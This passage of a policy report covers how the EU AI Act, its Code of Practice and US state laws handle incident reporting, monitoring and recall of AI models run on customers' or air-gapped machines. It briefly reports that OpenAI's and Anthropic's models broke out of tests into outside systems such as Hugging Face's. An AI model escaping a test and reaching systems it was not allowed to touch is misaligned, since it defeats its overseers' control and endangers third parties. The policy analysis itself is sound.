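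A customer who fine-tunes a model on a hosted service may not count as its modifier. The guidelines treat control of the weights as an important factor, and customers of OpenAI's service never receive them. OpenAI may therefore keep the developer's duties for the tuned models.

### High-risk systems built on somebody else's model

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose chatbot's API to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it has not changed the model. Schnurr finds the case less clear if personnel staff use an ordinary chatbot to summarise CVs and then do the ranking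 themselves.

The original provider still has to help. Under the Omnibus, this can include technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. However, an exclusion in the terms of service may not keep a provider's own product out of the high-risk category. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider can't rely on such an exclusion if its marketing promotes the excluded use.

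The system builder also needs a written agreement with whoever supplies the model, covering the information and technical access the builder needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of these cooperation duties punishable by fines. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. Read literally, the rule would require an agreement between Moonshot and every company that builds a high-risk system on downloaded Kimi weights, although Moonshot has no list of those companies. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on this part of the Act in June.

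The same rules could discourage updates. Schnurr describes a vendor that replaces the model inside a recruitment system with a newer version, which noticeably changes the system's accuracy. If the original safety assessment did not anticipate the change, the system may need a new assessment. That expense gives system builders a reason to keep an old model running for as long as the host allows, even if the new one is harder to misuse.

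### Incident reports, monitoring and recall

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires the builder of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The builder usually has 15 days to report, but only 10 if somebody dies and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The builder must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

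Model developers report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Article 55 requires them to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents without undue delay (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This duty is already in force. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) says that OpenAI told European regulators in the summer that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Herbosch and Bastians consider that incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. OpenAI also had the advantage of running the models in its own test, which it would lack if they ran on a customer's premises.

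Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires builders of high-risk systems to collect data on how their products perform in use. Deployers may have to supply much of that data. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the builders' monitoring plans.

Several provisions deal with recall. Article 20 requires a system builder to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If one company developed both the model and the system, the Omnibus in many cases lets the AI Office order the system's recall itself, after notifying the national authority. The AI Office can also inspect that company's premises in the EU and order it to retain data. Such an order could preserve a customer's future prompts, but not those the company had already deleted under zero data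 retention (ZDR).

A recall order to a developer can't stop copies of weights that it has already published.

The Omnibus acknowledges this in one area. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, if their providers lack reasonable safeguards. The explanatory notes in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, suggest that providers monitor for misuse when they keep "effective control" of a system, for instance by offering it through a website. The notes also say that what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the system, and they mention open-source releases.

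### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns the duties in Articles 53 and 55 into specific measures. Signing is voluntary, but the articles bind developers either way. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated this October, points out that following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. Only formal technical standards can do that, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

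The Code's safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk. Several of its measures matter when such a model runs on other companies' machines:

- Safeguards must withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning well enough for the way the developer releases the model.
- The developer must gather information about the model after release, for example from users and outside researchers.
- It must tell system builders and users how to report serious incidents to it.
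- If it finds the risks unacceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

The requirement for robust safeguards is probably the most useful one for open weights, because the developer can meet it before release. Measures that depend on control after release are much weaker. For example, the Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights, but a developer that can no longer monitor a copy may never discover that it was stolen.

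The Code also requires a developer to decide who in the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The developer must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, computing power and information. For Fable on Bedrock, Anthropic could appoint a risk owner and still be unable to show that person any prompts.

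### Example: a fatal accident on an air-gapped machine

Suppose a gas supplier in Germany uses an AI tool to help control the pressure in its pipes. The tool runs on a machine with no outside connection. A software company built it on a developer's model and put it on the market in January 2028, so the high-risk rules apply. On 1 March 2028 the tool misjudges the pressure and a worker dies in an explosion.

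| Company | How it finds out | What it must do | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas supplier | From its own staff | Tell the software company, then the authority | Immediately |
| Software company | From the gas supplier | Report to the German authority and investigate | 11 March |
| Developer, if its model has systemic risk | From one of the other two, or from the news | Report to the AI Office | Without undue delay; ten days after it learns its model was involved, if it signed the Code |

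The software company's deadline may start before the company knows about the accident. Article 73 counts the ten days from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. If the gas supplier waits until 8 March to call, the software company has only three days left. If the ten days start with the call, it has until 18 March. The software company should therefore require its customers by contract to report accidents the same day.

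The developer has no logs, but it can ask the gas supplier for them. The supplier should have some, because Article 26 makes deployers keep the logs under their control for at least six months. But these may record only when the tool ran and what it did, not the full text the model read and wrote. The developer can also run the same version of the model on its own machines and try to reproduce the mistake. If it succeeds, it can warn its other customers and prepare a fix, which someone then has to carry to the machine.

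Evidence could disappear in the meantime. If the gas supplier used an appliance like Cirrascale's, any unsaved sessions would already be gone. The usual update, which replaces the server and erases the old one, would then destroy much of what investigators still needed. The gas supplier should copy the records and leave the old server alone until the authority agrees to its removal.

The developer can't switch the tool off, but the German authority can order the gas supplier, which owns the building where the machine is, to stop using it.

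If the same accident had happened in December 2026, Article 73 would probably not have required a report. The developer's duty under Article 55 would have applied only once somebody had told the developer about the accident. Other laws, such as those on workplace accidents, might still have required reports. If a hacker had caused the explosion by exploiting a flaw in the machine's software, the machine's manufacturer might also have had to report the flaw under the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* rules that began on 11 September 2026.

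Article 2 of the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so none of the Act's duties apply to them (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Armed forces and intelligence agencies are obvious customers for air-gapped machines, so the Act won't cover some of the deployments that developers also can't see.

### California, New York and the White House

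California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are binding. Both apply mainly to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train the largest models, though some of SB 53's duties also cover smaller developers.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety plan | Developer must publish and follow one | Much the same |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it happened |

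SB 53 covers models that a developer makes available for others to use, modify or copy, so a developer can't avoid the law by handing over the weights. But the reporting deadlines in both states start when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that can't see its model's traffic can learn of an incident months after it happens and still report on time.

California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. The theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a bank extracted the weights from a sealed server and sold them, the developer would not have to tell California until someone was hurt. A developer that had signed the EU's Code would have to report the theft within five days of learning of it.

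Neither state requires developers to be able to recall their models. A stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, but only the copies they controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six, although both run other developers' models for customers. An auditor could check whether Anthropic follows its own procedures, but would need AWS's permission to examine how AWS reviews Fable traffic.

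The federal government has stronger powers when it chooses to use them, as its export-control order to Anthropic in June showed.

### Why car recalls work better

Carmakers can recall a faulty car because every car has its own identification number and the authorities keep a register of owners. In the United States, the manufacturer uses state registration records to find the current owner, sends a letter and repairs the car for free. EU medical device rules similarly require suppliers to record which companies and hospitals received a device, and to keep the records for at least 10 years, or 15 for implants.

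| What a recall needs | Cars and medical devices | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A way to identify each unit | Serial or batch number | Server numbers for on-site Gemini; nothing for ordinary copies of weights |
| A list of holders | Vehicle registers, suppliers' records | Customer accounts and licences; nothing for public downloads |
| A limited number of units | Owners can't duplicate them | Anyone with readable weights can copy them |
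| A willing holder | Most owners want safe brakes | Someone misusing a model wants to keep it |

A sealed machine is the most like a car, because Google knows the server's identification numbers and which customer ordered it, and so could send a recall notice to the right address. A developer that gives each licensee a differently fingerprinted copy has something like a serial number, although any copy made from it carries the same fingerprint. There is no equivalent of the vehicle register for downloaded weights.

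The holders' motives matter even more than the missing list. If a manufacturer recalls 1,000 cars with bad brakes and 700 owners respond, the recall removes about 70% of the danger. But if 1,000 people hold a dangerous model, five of them plan to misuse it, and 700 delete their copies on request, the five will probably be among the 300 who don't. The recall may then remove almost none of the danger from deliberate misuse. It would still help against an accidental fault, since the other holders want the model to work properly.

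A law could require companies that license weights commercially to keep a register of holders, as medical suppliers do. A register would be cheap and would speed up warnings to holders. It would not help with open-weight models unless developers stopped offering anonymous downloads.

### The case against heavier duties for developers

Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that in July, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems, senior European Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. By November the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). But the break-ins are a weaker argument for monitoring a hospital's private server, because they began in tests, where a developer can watch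 everything without reading a customer's prompts.

A hospital may have bought that server so that patients' records would never leave the building. If a law required the developer to monitor it, either some of those records would go to another company or trusted software would have to search them on site, an approach that is still largely unproven. European privacy law would still apply.

Sovereignty is another objection to a law requiring a remote off switch in every sealed machine. The switch would let an American developer disable a European gas supplier's tool, and the US government could order the developer to use it. A government that buys an air-gapped machine because it will keep working in a crisis has good reason to refuse a switch controlled from abroad.

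Developers also object to being held responsible for models they don't control. Moonshot can't report an accident it never hears about or repair a copy it can't reach. If it were liable for every downstream use, it might stop releasing weights, which would hurt the hospitals and researchers who use them responsibly. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for high-risk use could turn many ordinary customers into providers. Schnurr's paper had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have a commercial interest in the outcome, but the concern is reasonable.

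Tying a developer's duties to its control over a model has a weakness, because the developer chooses how to release the model and can reduce its duties by giving up the weights. The law can prevent this by putting the developer's heaviest duties before release, when it still has full control, and requiring stronger safeguards for a model it won't be able to correct. After release, it makes more sense to require monitoring from the host and prompt reports from the customer, since they can see what happened.
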